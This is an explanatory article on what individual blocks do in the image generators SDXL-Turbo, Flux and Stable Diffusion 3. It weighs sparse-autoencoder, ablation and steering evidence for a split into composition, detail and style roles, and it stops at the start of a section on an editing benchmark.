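# What different blocks do in image generators: sparse-feature evidence from SDXL-Turbo, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

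## The two architectures, and what it means for a block to specialize

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-known open ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image is left. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which Stability AI published in 2023, does this with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image representation, processes it at a bottleneck and enlarges it again. Its successor Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Black Forest Labs' Flux models instead use a transformer, a long stack of blocks nearly identical in form that all work at the same resolution.

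In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) placed sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few recurring patterns) inside four blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. Their preliminary hypothesis is that one block sets composition, another adds local detail and a third fills in colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth remained unclear. Researchers disagree about whether the blocks of Flux and SD3 divide the work in a comparable way. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because a "block" in SDXL contains many more layers than a "block" in Flux, and people mean at least three different things when they say that a block specializes.

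### Denoising in a latent space

During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy version. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes its estimate a little at a time, and each pass of the network is one denoising step. Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels. Later ones moved to a latent space, a compressed representation of the image, and their core network shifted towards transformers (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the image. In SDXL it turns a 1024 × 1024 image into a 128 × 128 grid of short vectors. The denoising network works on that grid, and the autoencoder's decoder converts the result back into pixels. The decoder also affects the finest texture. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) trained a better autoencoder to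 improve local, high-frequency detail, and left most of the composition to the denoising network. So "detail" attributed to a block means detail at the scale of the latent grid.

SD3 and Flux differ from SDXL in their training as well as in their architecture. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, trained SD3 with rectified flow, in which the noisy latent $z_t$ lies on a straight line between a clean latent $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$:

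$$z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon .$$

In rectified flow, a straight line connects the image at $t=0$ to pure noise at $t=1$, and the network predicts the direction along that line. Flux uses rectified flow, according to its developers. A difference between SDXL-Turbo and Flux may therefore come from how they were trained rather than from the difference between U-Nets and transformers.

Both families also have distilled few-step models, which are trained to generate in one to four steps what a parent model generates in dozens. SDXL has SDXL-Turbo, and the first Flux generation has FLUX.1-schnell. FLUX.1-dev, the other open version, has the same architecture as schnell but takes more steps (published examples use 25 or 50).

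### The SDXL U-Net

SDXL-Turbo's autoencoder represents a 512 × 512 image as a 64 × 64 grid. In the down path, convolutional layers (layers that mix neighbouring positions) process the grid, and downsamplers shrink it to 32 × 32 and then to 16 × 16. The bottleneck works at 16 × 16, and the up path then enlarges the grid through 32 × 32 back to 64 × 64. At each size, skip connections carry feature maps from the down path directly to the up path, so information can bypass the bottleneck.

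The prompt enters SDXL through transformer layers, which sit between the convolutions. Each transformer layer has three parts. Self-attention gives each image position a weighted mixture of information from all other positions. Cross-attention does the same with information from the prompt, which a frozen text encoder has already turned into a list of vectors. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then transforms each position separately. Podell and colleagues used no transformer layers at the largest size, two per block at the middle size and ten per block at the smallest. They also dropped the smallest level of earlier Stable Diffusion models. The U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters.

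SDXL-Turbo's U-Net has eleven cross-attention blocks, each named by its path, its stage on that path and its position within the stage, with the numbers counted from zero. In the order they run, they are down.1.0, down.1.1, down.2.0, down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0, up.0.1, up.0.2, up.1.0, up.1.1 and up.1.2. Surkov and colleagues studied down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1, which run one after another around the bottleneck and have ten transformer layers each. All four work on the 16 × 16 grid, so the proposed split between composition, detail and style is among blocks of equal resolution.

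Every block reads a running representation, the residual stream, and adds something to it. For block $\ell$ at grid position $(i,j)$, with prompt embedding $c$,

$$D[\ell]^{out}_{ij}=D[\ell]^{in}_{ij}+\mathcal{T}[\ell]\big(D[\ell]^{in},c\big)_{ij}.$$

The added term is the block update, $\Delta D[\ell]_{ij}=D[\ell]^{out}_{ij}-D[\ell]^{in}_{ij}$, which isolates what this block contributed. The residual stream also contains everything that earlier blocks wrote into it, so finding "tree" in the stream after some block does not by itself show that the block put it there.

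### The multimodal diffusion transformer

SD3 introduced the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), and Flux builds on it. The model cuts the latent grid into 2 × 2 patches and turns each patch into a vector called an image token. Because the autoencoder has already reduced each side of the image by a factor of eight, a 512 × 512 image becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens and a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 4,096. Every block processes all the tokens, so the grid stays the same size throughout the model, with four times as many positions as the studied SDXL-Turbo blocks have for an image of the same size.

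The prompt becomes tokens too. In SDXL, the text vectors stay fixed while the image representation changes. In an MM-DiT, the text tokens have their own residual stream, and each block updates both streams. Esser and colleagues adopted this design because they thought a fixed text representation was "not ideal" and wanted information to flow both ways between text and image.

One such block works as follows. It first normalizes the tokens of each stream and computes queries, keys and values from them (in attention, a token's query vector is compared with every key, and the matches decide how much of each value it receives), with one set of weights for text and another for image. Then it joins the two lists and runs a single attention operation over them:

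$$\text{Attn}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{txt},Q_{img}]\,[K_{txt},K_{img}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)[V_{txt},V_{img}],$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. In FLUX.1 at 512 × 512 this covers 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, and any of them can draw on any other. The block splits the result back into two streams, adds it to each, and applies a separate MLP per stream. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, write this last step, for block $\ell$ and stream $s$, as

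$$x_{post}^{(\ell,s)}=x_{mid}^{(\ell,s)}+\text{gate}^{\ell,s}\odot \text{MLP}^{(\ell,s)}\big(\text{AdaLN}(x_{mid}^{(\ell,s)})\big).$$

Here $x_{mid}$ is the stream after attention, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and AdaLN (adaptive layer normalization) rescales and shifts the normalized vector. The model computes the scale, shift and gate from the current timestep and a one-vector summary of the prompt. This is called modulation, and it matters when describing a block's role because the gate can make the same block contribute strongly at one denoising step and weakly at another.

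FLUX.1 begins with such double-stream blocks. The rest are single-stream blocks, which put text and image tokens into one sequence and process both with shared weights. They also compute attention and MLP in parallel from the same input, whereas a double-stream block feeds the result of attention into the MLP. Black Forest Labs published no technical account of this design, so this description relies on *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which reconstructs it from the source code. Greenberg could only guess at the motive, and suggests that the design is an efficient way to add capacity.

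The models also differ in how they represent position. SD3 adds position information once, at the input, while Flux applies it to the queries and keys of every attention layer (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *FreeFlux*). SDXL-Turbo has no explicit position encoding, but its blocks still receive position information. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a position's row and column from the input to each of the four blocks, with accuracies between 95.6% and 99.4%.

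### Block counts, and a mismatch of units

FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks, 57 in all. Researchers usually number them from 0, so block 18 is the last double-stream block. The number of blocks in SD3 depends on the size of the model. Esser and colleagues trained a range of sizes, in which a model with $d$ blocks has token vectors of length $64d$ and $d$ attention heads. Their 2-billion-parameter model has 24 blocks, and their largest, with 8 billion parameters, has 38.

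SD3.5-medium, a later release, again has 24 blocks, all double-stream. Mazur and colleagues report that 13 of them have an extra attention operation among image tokens only. Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 medium* page lists this operation in the "first 12" layers. Both probably refer to the same layers, since layers 0 to 12 make 13 layers.

Block numbers from FLUX.1 do not carry over to its successors. The configuration file for FLUX.2-dev on Hugging Face lists 8 double-stream and 48 single-stream blocks, so the switch to shared weights comes far earlier than in FLUX.1. Black Forest Labs (2025) also coupled this model to a large vision-language model and combined generation with editing. Hugging Face's documentation page *Flux2* describes it as an entirely new architecture, pre-trained from scratch. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) already list support for a FLUX.3.

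| Model | Blocks | Transformer layers per block |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL and SDXL-Turbo | 11 cross-attention blocks | 2 or 10 (10 in the four studied) |
| SD3, largest version | 38 double-stream | 1 |
| SD3.5-medium | 24 double-stream, 13 with extra image-only attention | 1 |
| FLUX.1 | 19 double-stream, 38 single-stream | 1 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 8 double-stream, 48 single-stream | 1 |

The last column shows why blocks are hard to compare across these models. The update studied for an SDXL block is the result of ten rounds of attention and MLP, while a Flux block applies only one. All of SD3.5-medium has fewer layers than three of the four studied SDXL blocks combined, and FLUX.1 has fewer layers than six such blocks would. If two neighbouring Flux blocks look alike, that is only weak evidence against specialization at the scale of SDXL blocks, because two neighbouring layers inside up.0.1 might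 look alike too. A fair comparison would group about ten consecutive Flux blocks together or examine the SDXL blocks layer by layer.

The gap in parameter count is much smaller. FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, or about 210 million per block on average. Six of SDXL's eleven blocks have ten layers each, and they share 2.6 billion parameters with the rest of the U-Net, so they average at most about 430 million each. These figures are rough, but they show that a Flux block has substantial capacity even though it performs few successive operations.

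### Sparse autoencoders

In SDXL-Turbo a block update at one position is a vector of 1,280 numbers, and single numbers in it rarely have a readable meaning. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if it gives each concept a direction of its own, lets the directions overlap a little, and uses only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, each a single linear layer, and Surkov and colleagues use this form:

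$$s=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W^{enc}(h-b_{pre})+b_{act})\big),\qquad h'=W^{dec}s+b_{pre}=\sum_{\rho}s_\rho\,\mathbf f_\rho+b_{pre}.$$

The input $h$ is the vector to explain, with $d$ entries. The encoder produces $n_f$ coefficients, where $n_f$ is larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative ones to zero. The decoder adds up the directions $\mathbf f_\rho$, which are the columns of $W^{dec}$, each weighted by its coefficient. A feature is a direction together with its coefficient. The vectors $b_{pre}$ and $b_{act}$ are learned offsets. For SDXL-Turbo, the dictionary had 5,120 features, four times the length of the input, and $k$ ranged from 10 in the first working version to 160 in the best one.

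In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary has four directions, $\mathbf f_1=(1,0)$, $\mathbf f_2=(0,1)$, $\mathbf f_3=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\mathbf f_4=(-1,0)$, and the encoder uses the same four vectors as its rows. The parameters are $b_{pre}=(1,1)$, $b_{act}=0$ and $k=1$, and the input is $h=(4.4,\,4.7)$.

1. Subtracting $b_{pre}$ gives $(3.4,\,3.7)$.
2. The products with the four rows are $3.4$, $3.7$, $5.0$ and $-3.4$.
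3. TopK keeps only the $5.0$, so $s=(0,0,5,0)$.
4. The decoder returns $5\times(0.6,\,0.8)+(1,1)=(4,\,5)$.

The reconstruction differs from the input by $(0.4,\,-0.3)$, a distance of 0.5. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared distance $\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$ small over many inputs. A small extra term in the loss helps activate features that would otherwise never become active. Papers often report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in $h$ that $h'$ reproduces.

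Optimizing this objective produces the features without using human categories such as composition or style. People or a vision-language model name the features afterwards.

The same SAE runs at every position of the grid, so each feature yields a small map of where in the image it is active. Features can also be used for steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction during generation. In the toy case, steering with $\mathbf f_3$ at strength 2 changes the update from $(4.4,\,4.7)$ to $(5.6,\,6.3)$. Steering modifies the original vector rather than the SAE's reconstruction of it, so the SAE's error does not affect the image.

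A transcoder, which Mazur and colleagues use on Flux and SD3.5-medium, has a similar sparse code but predicts an MLP's output from its input. This lets researchers trace how features in one block contribute to features in a later one.

### Three senses of specialization

One kind of evidence that a block specializes is what its features respond to. Surkov and colleagues averaged a feature's activation over all positions in each generated image, then looked at the images with the highest averages. One feature in mid.0, for example, is active on the lower right part of faces. This evidence is correlational. The feature may respond to a face that other blocks have already produced, and someone naming the feature from a dozen images may pick the wrong common element.

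A different claim is that changing a block's features has a characteristic effect on the image, and this takes steering to establish. For a prompt about a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, subtracting one feature of down.2.1 removed the umbrellas or tents from the scene. That is causal evidence, with a catch in the dosage. The modified update was

$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+\beta\,S^{\rho}_{ij}\,\mathbf f_\rho ,$$

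where $S^{\rho}_{ij}$ is the feature's own activation at that position. A value of $\beta=-1$ cancels the feature. The published example used $\beta=-6$, which drives the update well past zero in the opposite direction, and later layers then receive an input that they may seldom meet in normal operation. An effect at that strength shows what the direction can do, which may be more than it does in an ordinary image.

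The third sense concerns ablation, which removes the block's whole update, so that $D^{out}=D^{in}$, to show what the image loses. When Surkov and colleagues ablated down.2.1, object sizes, orientations and framing changed. When they ablated up.0.0, local details suffered but the composition stayed mostly intact. They judged this by eye, on five prompts. Ablation needs no SAE, so an SAE's faults cannot affect the result. The evidence for specialization is that different blocks cause different kinds of damage. The amount of damage is a poor guide on its own, because a block can be indispensable just because everything passes through it, and damage can be slight because other blocks or a skip connection make up for the loss. The mismatch of units affects this test most, because removing an SDXL block takes out ten successive layers and removing a Flux block takes out one. Removing a Flux block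 should therefore do less damage even if the two models divide their work identically.

A block can look specialized in one of these senses and not in another, and mid.0 is the clearest case. The heatmaps and top images for most of its features agree well enough for a person to name the features. Yet steering them changes the picture only slightly, and the researchers found the effect of removing the whole block hard to describe. So mid.0 looks specialized in what it responds to, but nobody has yet shown that it has a specialized effect on the image.

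## What the four SDXL-Turbo blocks do

SDXL users were already calling down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder inside the model. Surkov and colleagues knew both names when they first posted their paper in October 2024, under the title *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. (The retitled version, *One-Step is Enough*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.) They had some idea of what they would find when they read the features, so their study is not a blind test of those two roles. It also provides thousands of features that nobody chose in advance, a map of where in the picture each one is active, and a first description of the two blocks in between, which had no agreed role.

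### What earlier experiments had found

You can find out what a layer does by giving it a different prompt from the rest of the network and seeing which prompt the picture matches. *P+* (Voynov, Chu et al., 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older U-Net with 16 cross-attention layers on grids from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64. The model drew a red lizard when the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the high-resolution layers received "red cube". Swapping the prompts produced a green cube.

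They then drew 64 random pairs of prompts of the form "green bicycle, oil painting", and switched layers from the first prompt to the second in growing groups, starting with the coarsest. They scored the images with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors whose similarity measures how well a picture fits a phrase. Switching only the coarse layers was enough to change the object. The colour changed fully only when the finest layers had the new prompt too. Style fell in between, and every layer contributed to it.

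That result does not apply directly to SDXL. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the division of roles follows resolution, but the four SDXL-Turbo blocks all work on the same 16 × 16 grid, so something other than resolution must separate a composition block from a style block. It is also a little surprising that style depends so much on one block if every layer contributes to it.

An early result on SDXL itself came from style transfer, which copies the look of one picture onto different content. IP-Adapter, a common tool for this, feeds a reference picture into the cross-attention layers, but it tends to copy objects from the reference along with its look. In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Spinelli and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of each attention block and found that two stood out. The block up_blocks.0.attentions.1 (up.0.1 in the naming used here) captured colour, material and atmosphere, while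 down_blocks.2.attentions.1 (down.2.1) captured structure and composition. Feeding the reference into up.0.1 alone was usually enough to copy a style, and down.2.1 mattered only when layout counted as part of the style, which they say "varies from person to person".

The users' nicknames and *InstantStyle* are probably better counted as one observation than as two independent sources. For the name "style block", Surkov and colleagues cite a 2024 video tutorial by Matteo Spinelli, who is also *InstantStyle*'s second author.

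Fine-tuning provides separate evidence that blocks do different things. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small trainable addition to a model's frozen weights. The B-LoRA method, which Wang and colleagues name as one of their inspirations, adds LoRAs to only two SDXL blocks and trains them together on a single image. After training, one LoRA holds mostly content and the other mostly style, so a user can combine the content of one image with the style of another. The training objective doesn't require this split, which arises because the two blocks learn different things from the same image.

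Papers that build on B-LoRA found the split useful but rough. *UnZipLoRA* (2024) calls it coarse-grained because B-LoRA cannot recover a subject's unstylized appearance from a stylized picture. UnZipLoRA instead spreads both subject and style over more blocks. *AnyStyle* (2026) reports that the coarse split often lets the subject leak into the result.

To account for the background, Hu (2026) applied the prompt-swapping test to SDXL one block at a time in *Abstract-LoRA*. Replacing "a woman taking a selfie" with "a man taking a selfie" in one block changed the person but not the background. In another block, replacing "a plain background" with "a complex background" changed the scene but not the person. Hu then gave the background block its own LoRA. On pictures with architectural backgrounds, similarity to the content image rose from 0.389 to 0.543, while similarity to the style image fell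 from 0.919 to 0.872. So the extra block carried background information that the other two had missed, but it also interfered with the style, which should not happen if content and style were fully separate.

All of these methods start with a category a person picked (object, colour, style, background) and look for the block that affects it most. They would miss a block whose function has no everyday name. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem during training, because people apply categories only when they interpret the features.

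### Choosing four blocks out of eleven

Training an autoencoder for every block would have taken a lot of compute, so Surkov and colleagues first looked for the blocks that most affect the picture. They removed the update of each of the eleven cross-attention blocks in turn and compared the results for five prompts, including a cartoon dog with a ball, an astronaut riding a pig on the moon, and a subway train with frogs on the seats. Four neighbouring blocks around the bottleneck had relatively large effects, especially down.2.1 and up.0.1. Removing down.2.1 disrupted the composition, and removing up.0.1 took away most colours and textures. The effects of removing mid.0 and up.0.0 were subtler.

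Part of that ranking was to be expected, because all four chosen blocks are among the six large ones with ten transformer layers, while the other five have only two. Size alone does not explain the result, though, since the other two large blocks, down.2.0 and up.0.2, were not selected. Nobody has examined the features of those two blocks in the same way. The four blocks were chosen for showing the most visible damage on five prompts, so this procedure would have missed anything down.2.0 and up.0.2 do that is hard to see in those pictures.

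### Training on block updates

The autoencoders read block updates and not the residual stream, and this choice is what makes the comparison between blocks possible. With training on the stream, a feature for kitchens could have turned up in all four dictionaries even if only one block had written it. (A block can still write a second copy of something it has read, so an update shows who wrote a thing, and not always who wrote it first.)

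To collect training data, the researchers ran SDXL-Turbo in one step on 1.5 million prompts from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for web images. Each image gives 256 vectors per block (a 16 × 16 map), so the full set gives up to 384 million vectors per block. The researchers trained one autoencoder per block, and at the end of training, all 5,120 features in each had been active within the last 10 million training examples. They report that the SDXL-Turbo features also work with more denoising steps, and they later used a similar method on one block of Flux.

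The features capture more of some blocks than of others. The features named below come from the first working version of the autoencoder, which allows ten active features per position. This version explains 73.7% of the variance in down.2.1's updates, 67.1% in up.0.1's, 64.2% in up.0.0's and 58.8% in mid.0's. Doubling the number of active features to 20 raises all four figures, but mid.0 is still lowest at 66.5%. The autoencoder misses more of mid.0 than of any other block, which may be part of why mid.0's features are hard to pin down.

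Replacing a block's update with the autoencoder's reconstruction visibly changes the picture. For 100 random prompts, the researchers added up each pixel's differences in red, green and blue (the largest possible total is 765). The average was 65 for down.2.1 and between 40 and 44 for the other three blocks.

Steering leaves this error out. The researchers steered in three ways. The first uses the formula given earlier, which changes a feature by $\beta$ times its own activation, so it has no effect where the feature is inactive. The second replaces that activation with a hand-drawn map, which puts a feature where it would not otherwise occur, such as a tiger-fur texture on a pirate's face.

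The third is more drastic. The model receives an empty prompt, and the block's entire update gives way to a single feature:

$$D^{out\prime}_{ij}=D^{in}_{ij}+\gamma\,k\,\mu_\rho\,\mathbf f_\rho .$$

Here $\mu_\rho$ is the feature's average activation where it is active, $k$ is the number of features that may be active at one position, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The factor $k$ compensates for the missing features. With $k=10$ and $\gamma=1$, the feature has ten times its average strength at every position of the grid. The resulting image illustrates the feature, but the network would never be in that state in ordinary use. The rest of the network also affects the image. With the random seed the researchers used, SDXL-Turbo generates a green and brown nature scene when the prompt is empty, and the blocks they left alone still contribute to that scene.

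### The features, block by block

Much of the interpretation of the blocks concerns one prompt, a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. For each block, Surkov and colleagues took the nine features with the highest average activation and looked at where they were active, which other images activated them most, and how steering them changed the image.

Several features in **down.2.1** match phrases of the prompt almost directly. Feature 4539 matches "professor sloth", 4751 and 1226 match "wearing a tuxedo", and four others match "party". Subtracting one of these features removes or changes the matching part of the image. Subtracting 1674 removes the light chains in the background, subtracting 567 removes the people, and subtracting 4751 changes the suit into a different kind of suit. Looking at other images helps to correct first impressions of a feature. For example, 2881 is active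 on the suit, but the images that activate it most show costumed characters at festive occasions. With an empty prompt, these features often produce recognizable objects related to their usual content.

"Composition" only loosely describes what down.2.1 does. *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project page from EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the team works, describes the block as defining "what will be shown", which is closer to what the features look like. The paper lists machine-written descriptions for the first ten and last ten features in the dictionary, effectively a random sample because training starts from random values. Nearly all of them name a kind of object, garment or place: kitchen interiors, brooches, eyewear, sneakers, spectator seating. Only one, "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", is clearly about how things are arranged. A few name materials, such as rustic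 wood and knitted textiles, which one might have expected in the style block. Among the features that the researchers selected by hand, the top examples are cartoon characters for number 4998 and anime characters for number 4074, so down.2.1 also has some influence on drawing style.

The evidence for composition in the ordinary sense (size, orientation, framing) comes instead from the ablation and from Wang and colleagues' layout result. The two readings are compatible, because a block that determines which objects are in a scene, and where, will also determine much of its layout. But the name "the composition block" suggests a narrower function than the features support.

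**up.0.1.** These features are hard to match with phrases in the prompt, though an indirect link is often plausible. Features 2727, 500 and 1700 alter light and shadow, which may relate to "a cinematic shot". Feature 2314 affects the texture of animal hair, and several features contribute to the glowing lights in the background. Surkov and colleagues found it remarkable that adding and subtracting the same feature often has opposite effects. For example, feature 3936 makes things blue in one direction and orange in the other, and feature 500 produces light in one direction and shadow in the other.

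Turning on up.0.1 features everywhere with an empty prompt produces images that look like textures. Turning them on in a small area of a normal picture changes that area and leaves most of the rest unchanged. In one demonstration, the researchers used a brush tool to paint several of these features into a picture one after another, and each edit stayed where they put it. The hand-picked features include a leopard print, tiger stripes, a giraffe pattern and the flare of the sun.

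The randomly sampled features fit the style label less clearly. One up.0.1 feature has Navajo rugs and kilim pillows as its top examples, which fits the label. Another has a Ukrainian patriarch and Angela Merkel speaking to the press, a third has a baseball team, and a fourth has open books with photographs. These examples do not refute the style reading, because the prompts describe whole images and a feature may respond to only a small part of an image, perhaps the lighting of faces at a press conference. Still, someone who did not know the block's nickname might well have described some of these features as representing objects or occasions.

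Features in **up.0.0** activate on small details, such as the buttons on a suit (feature 775), collars (1550), an animal's lower jaw (153) and the upper part of a tent (5005). Steering had the expected effect for six of the nine features. With an empty prompt, the images were abstract and had no clear relation to the feature's usual content, so the figure omits them.

The researchers think up.0.0 features need a fitting context because they often depend on related features in the blocks before and after. Feature 1941, for ears, works when applied to the area of a cat's or a pirate's ears. This dependence would explain why up.0.0 features give good results on ordinary pictures and meaningless ones on an empty prompt. We would also expect it in a block that refines a scene laid out by an earlier block. Nobody has tested the dependence directly, for example by steering an up.0.0 feature with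 and without its presumed partner in down.2.1.

The features in **mid.0** are easy to interpret, but their effects are slight, as the previous section described. Besides the feature for the lower right of faces, the block has features for the left part of faces (4235), chests (1935), necks and what people wear around them (3067), and the left edge of the main object (5102). Another feature (473) is mostly active along the border of the image. Many of these combine a thing with a position. Surkov and colleagues suggest that the block encodes more abstract information, including positions and perhaps relations between objects.

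There are at least three possible explanations for mid.0's weak effects. The block may do little for the final picture, the skip connections around the bottleneck may compensate for changes to it, or the autoencoder may have missed the part of the update that matters. One comparison supports the third explanation. Replacing mid.0's update with its reconstruction changed the pixels by 44 on average, while steering a single mid.0 feature at $\beta=5$ changed them by 33 where the feature was active and 15 where it was not. The reconstruction error therefore affected the picture more than strongly steering a typical feature did. In the other three blocks, steering at the same strength has a bigger effect in the active region than the reconstruction error has on average. This evidence is only suggestive because the two measurements use different images. In RIEBench, an image-editing benchmark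 from the same paper, mid.0 again had little causal impact.

### Averages over many features

It is easy to read too much into nine features on one prompt. The researchers also computed several scores over a sample of about 1,280 features per block. Specificity measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble each other, using the average CLIP similarity between ten images drawn from the feature's top 5%. The texture score is the CLIP similarity between a feature's empty-prompt image and the word "texture". The colour distance measures how much the colours vary within the regions where a feature is active, using the same sum of red, green and blue differences as above. A feature that responds to one colour should have a low colour distance.

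In the table below, standard deviations are in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from published figures. The second-to-last is the change inside a feature's active region divided by the change outside it, and the last is the number of transformer layers that run after the block.

| Block | Specificity | Texture score | Colour distance | Change inside ÷ outside, β = −10 | Layers still to run |
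|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 (0.10) | 0.16 (0.02) | 86.2 (14.9) | 1.3 | 46 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 (0.10) | 0.14 (0.01) | 84.7 (16.3) | 2.1 | 36 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.18 (0.03) | 86.3 (16.5) | 2.7 | 26 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 (0.09) | 0.20 (0.02) | 73.8 (20.6) | 4.7 | 16 |
| Random images | 0.57 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.02) | 90.7 (54.9) | | |

Specificity scores support the claim that the features are meaningful. Features from all four blocks score well above random images, and above the 0.65 to 0.67 that single neurons reach. The scores give little evidence about whether the blocks have different roles, because they differ between blocks by less than one standard deviation.

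On average, up.0.1 features respond to regions of more uniform colour than features of the other three blocks do, as the style hypothesis predicts. The sample is large enough to make the averages precise (73.8, give or take about 1), and the researchers rightly call nearly all such differences statistically significant. But individual features from different blocks still overlap considerably. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a random up.0.1 feature has a lower colour distance than a random down.2.1 feature about 69% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The test may also be a bit unfair to the style hypothesis, since a feature for tiger stripes responds to orange and black together and so gets a high colour distance.

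The texture score separates some of the blocks better. On the same assumption, a random up.0.1 feature scores higher than a random down.2.1 feature about 92% of the time, but higher than a random up.0.0 feature only about 71% of the time. I would not rely on the absolute scores in the second comparison, because photographs of real textures score 0.18, which is below the up.0.1 average and no higher than the up.0.0 average.

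Generated images score as more texture-like than actual textures, so the score probably also reflects something else, such as the absence of any recognizable object. The up.0.0 images are consistent with this, because they look abstract and Surkov and colleagues saw no connection between them and the images that activate the same features.

Two further tests required a written description of each feature, which the researchers had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, write from example images. The tests were possible only for down.2.1, because the researchers found the descriptions unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose effects are subtler. For down.2.1, the descriptions matched the features' top images with a CLIP similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the descriptions. The descriptions matched the empty-prompt images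 almost as well, at 0.19. GPT-4o had not seen those images, so this is decent evidence that a down.2.1 feature causes the same kind of content that it responds to.

The second test went in the other direction, from descriptions to images. For each feature, the researchers generated images from the 100 captions closest in meaning to its description. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of those images, compared with 6% for random prompts. It covered more than 30% of the picture in 27% of them, compared with 0.1% for random prompts. Results varied widely between features, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in each case. No comparable figures exist for the blocks that supposedly handle detail and style, so down.2.1 has the best-supported role of the four.

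The locality measurement tests, for all four blocks, whether steering a feature changes the picture mainly where the feature is active. A pixel counts as inside if the feature's activation there is higher than at half of the positions in the image, and as outside if the activation is zero. At $\beta=-10$, the published pixel changes inside and outside are 148.2 and 116.0 for down.2.1, 69.2 and 32.2 for mid.0, 105.3 and 38.4 for up.0.0, and 125.0 and 26.8 for up.0.1.

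The paper's caption gives the order of these pairs as "outside/inside", which is almost certainly wrong. The text concludes that up.0.0 and up.0.1 features act more strongly inside the active area, which is true only if the first number is the inside one. If the caption were right, steering an up.0.1 feature would change the rest of the picture almost five times as much as the area where the feature is active, and the brush demonstrations would be impossible. The ratios in the table are therefore calculated with the first number as the inside value.

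On that reading, down.2.1 features change the whole picture nearly evenly, with a ratio of 1.3, while up.0.1 features mostly change the area where they are applied, with a ratio of 4.7. The four blocks rank in the same order at all four strengths tested, but their ratios differ less when features are added than when they are subtracted. At $\beta=+10$, the ratios range from 1.2 to 2.8.

This is the most consistent result in the study, but it can be partly explained without any division of labour, because the ranking matches the order in which the blocks run. After down.2.1 the network still has 46 transformer layers to go, each with a self-attention step that can carry a local change to other positions. After up.0.1 it has 16, so any change made earlier has more opportunities to spread. This cannot be the full explanation, since the change outside the active region drops from 116 for down.2.1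 to 32 for mid.0, which is far too much for ten extra layers to explain easily. A useful control would be to add a random direction of the same size to each block and see whether the spread follows the same order.

### From a hypothesis to a finding

From this evidence, Surkov and colleagues draw what they call a "preliminary hypothesis" that the blocks act as successive stages, with the details from up.0.0 building on what down.2.1 and mid.0 have already written. They propose "low-level semantics" as the role of mid.0 but concede that this role "remains less defined". The project page also presents the four roles as a hypothesis. It describes mid.0's role as "low-level abstract semantics", which shows how hard the role is to define, since "low-level" and "abstract" have conflicting implications.

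Later work has begun to drop the study's hedges. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) says the study's analysis "identifies" what each of the four blocks does, including mid.0. This is only a slight exaggeration for down.2.1 and up.0.1, because ablation, steering and the earlier style-transfer work all support the same conclusions about them. For up.0.0, the paper refers to "structural details", but "structural" is its own addition. For mid.0, it presents as a result the interpretation that the original researchers were least sure of.

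Their own experiments use part of this scheme to make SDXL-Turbo forget a concept, such as nudity, by retraining a single block. They use autoencoder features to find the block most strongly associated with the concept, then train that block to produce the update it would have produced without those features. In one-step generation, the method's success rate at forgetting was on average 36.34 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. This is good evidence that the concepts are concentrated enough for an edit to one block to work. It is weaker evidence about the blocks' roles, because removing a concept at one block can work even if another block determines whether the concept appears. In their example image, the features for nakedness were strongly active in down.2.1, which again fits a block that determines what is in the picture better than one that only arranges it.

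## An editing test of the SDXL-Turbo division of labour

Much of the evidence for the four roles comes from people looking at pictures and describing what changed. Surkov and colleagues also built a more systematic test, RIEBench, with 296 image edits of nine kinds, such as recolouring a bird or swapping one animal for another. For each edit, they use a formula to rank the autoencoder features by how much they differ between two images, then move the top-ranked features from one image into the other. If the blocks do different things, different kinds of edit should rely on different blocks.

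The results only partly fit the hypothesis. The style block, up.0.1, ranks first for colour, material and style, as expected. The composition block, down.2.1, hardly appears, even though removing it or steering its features changes pictures dramatically.

### How one edit works

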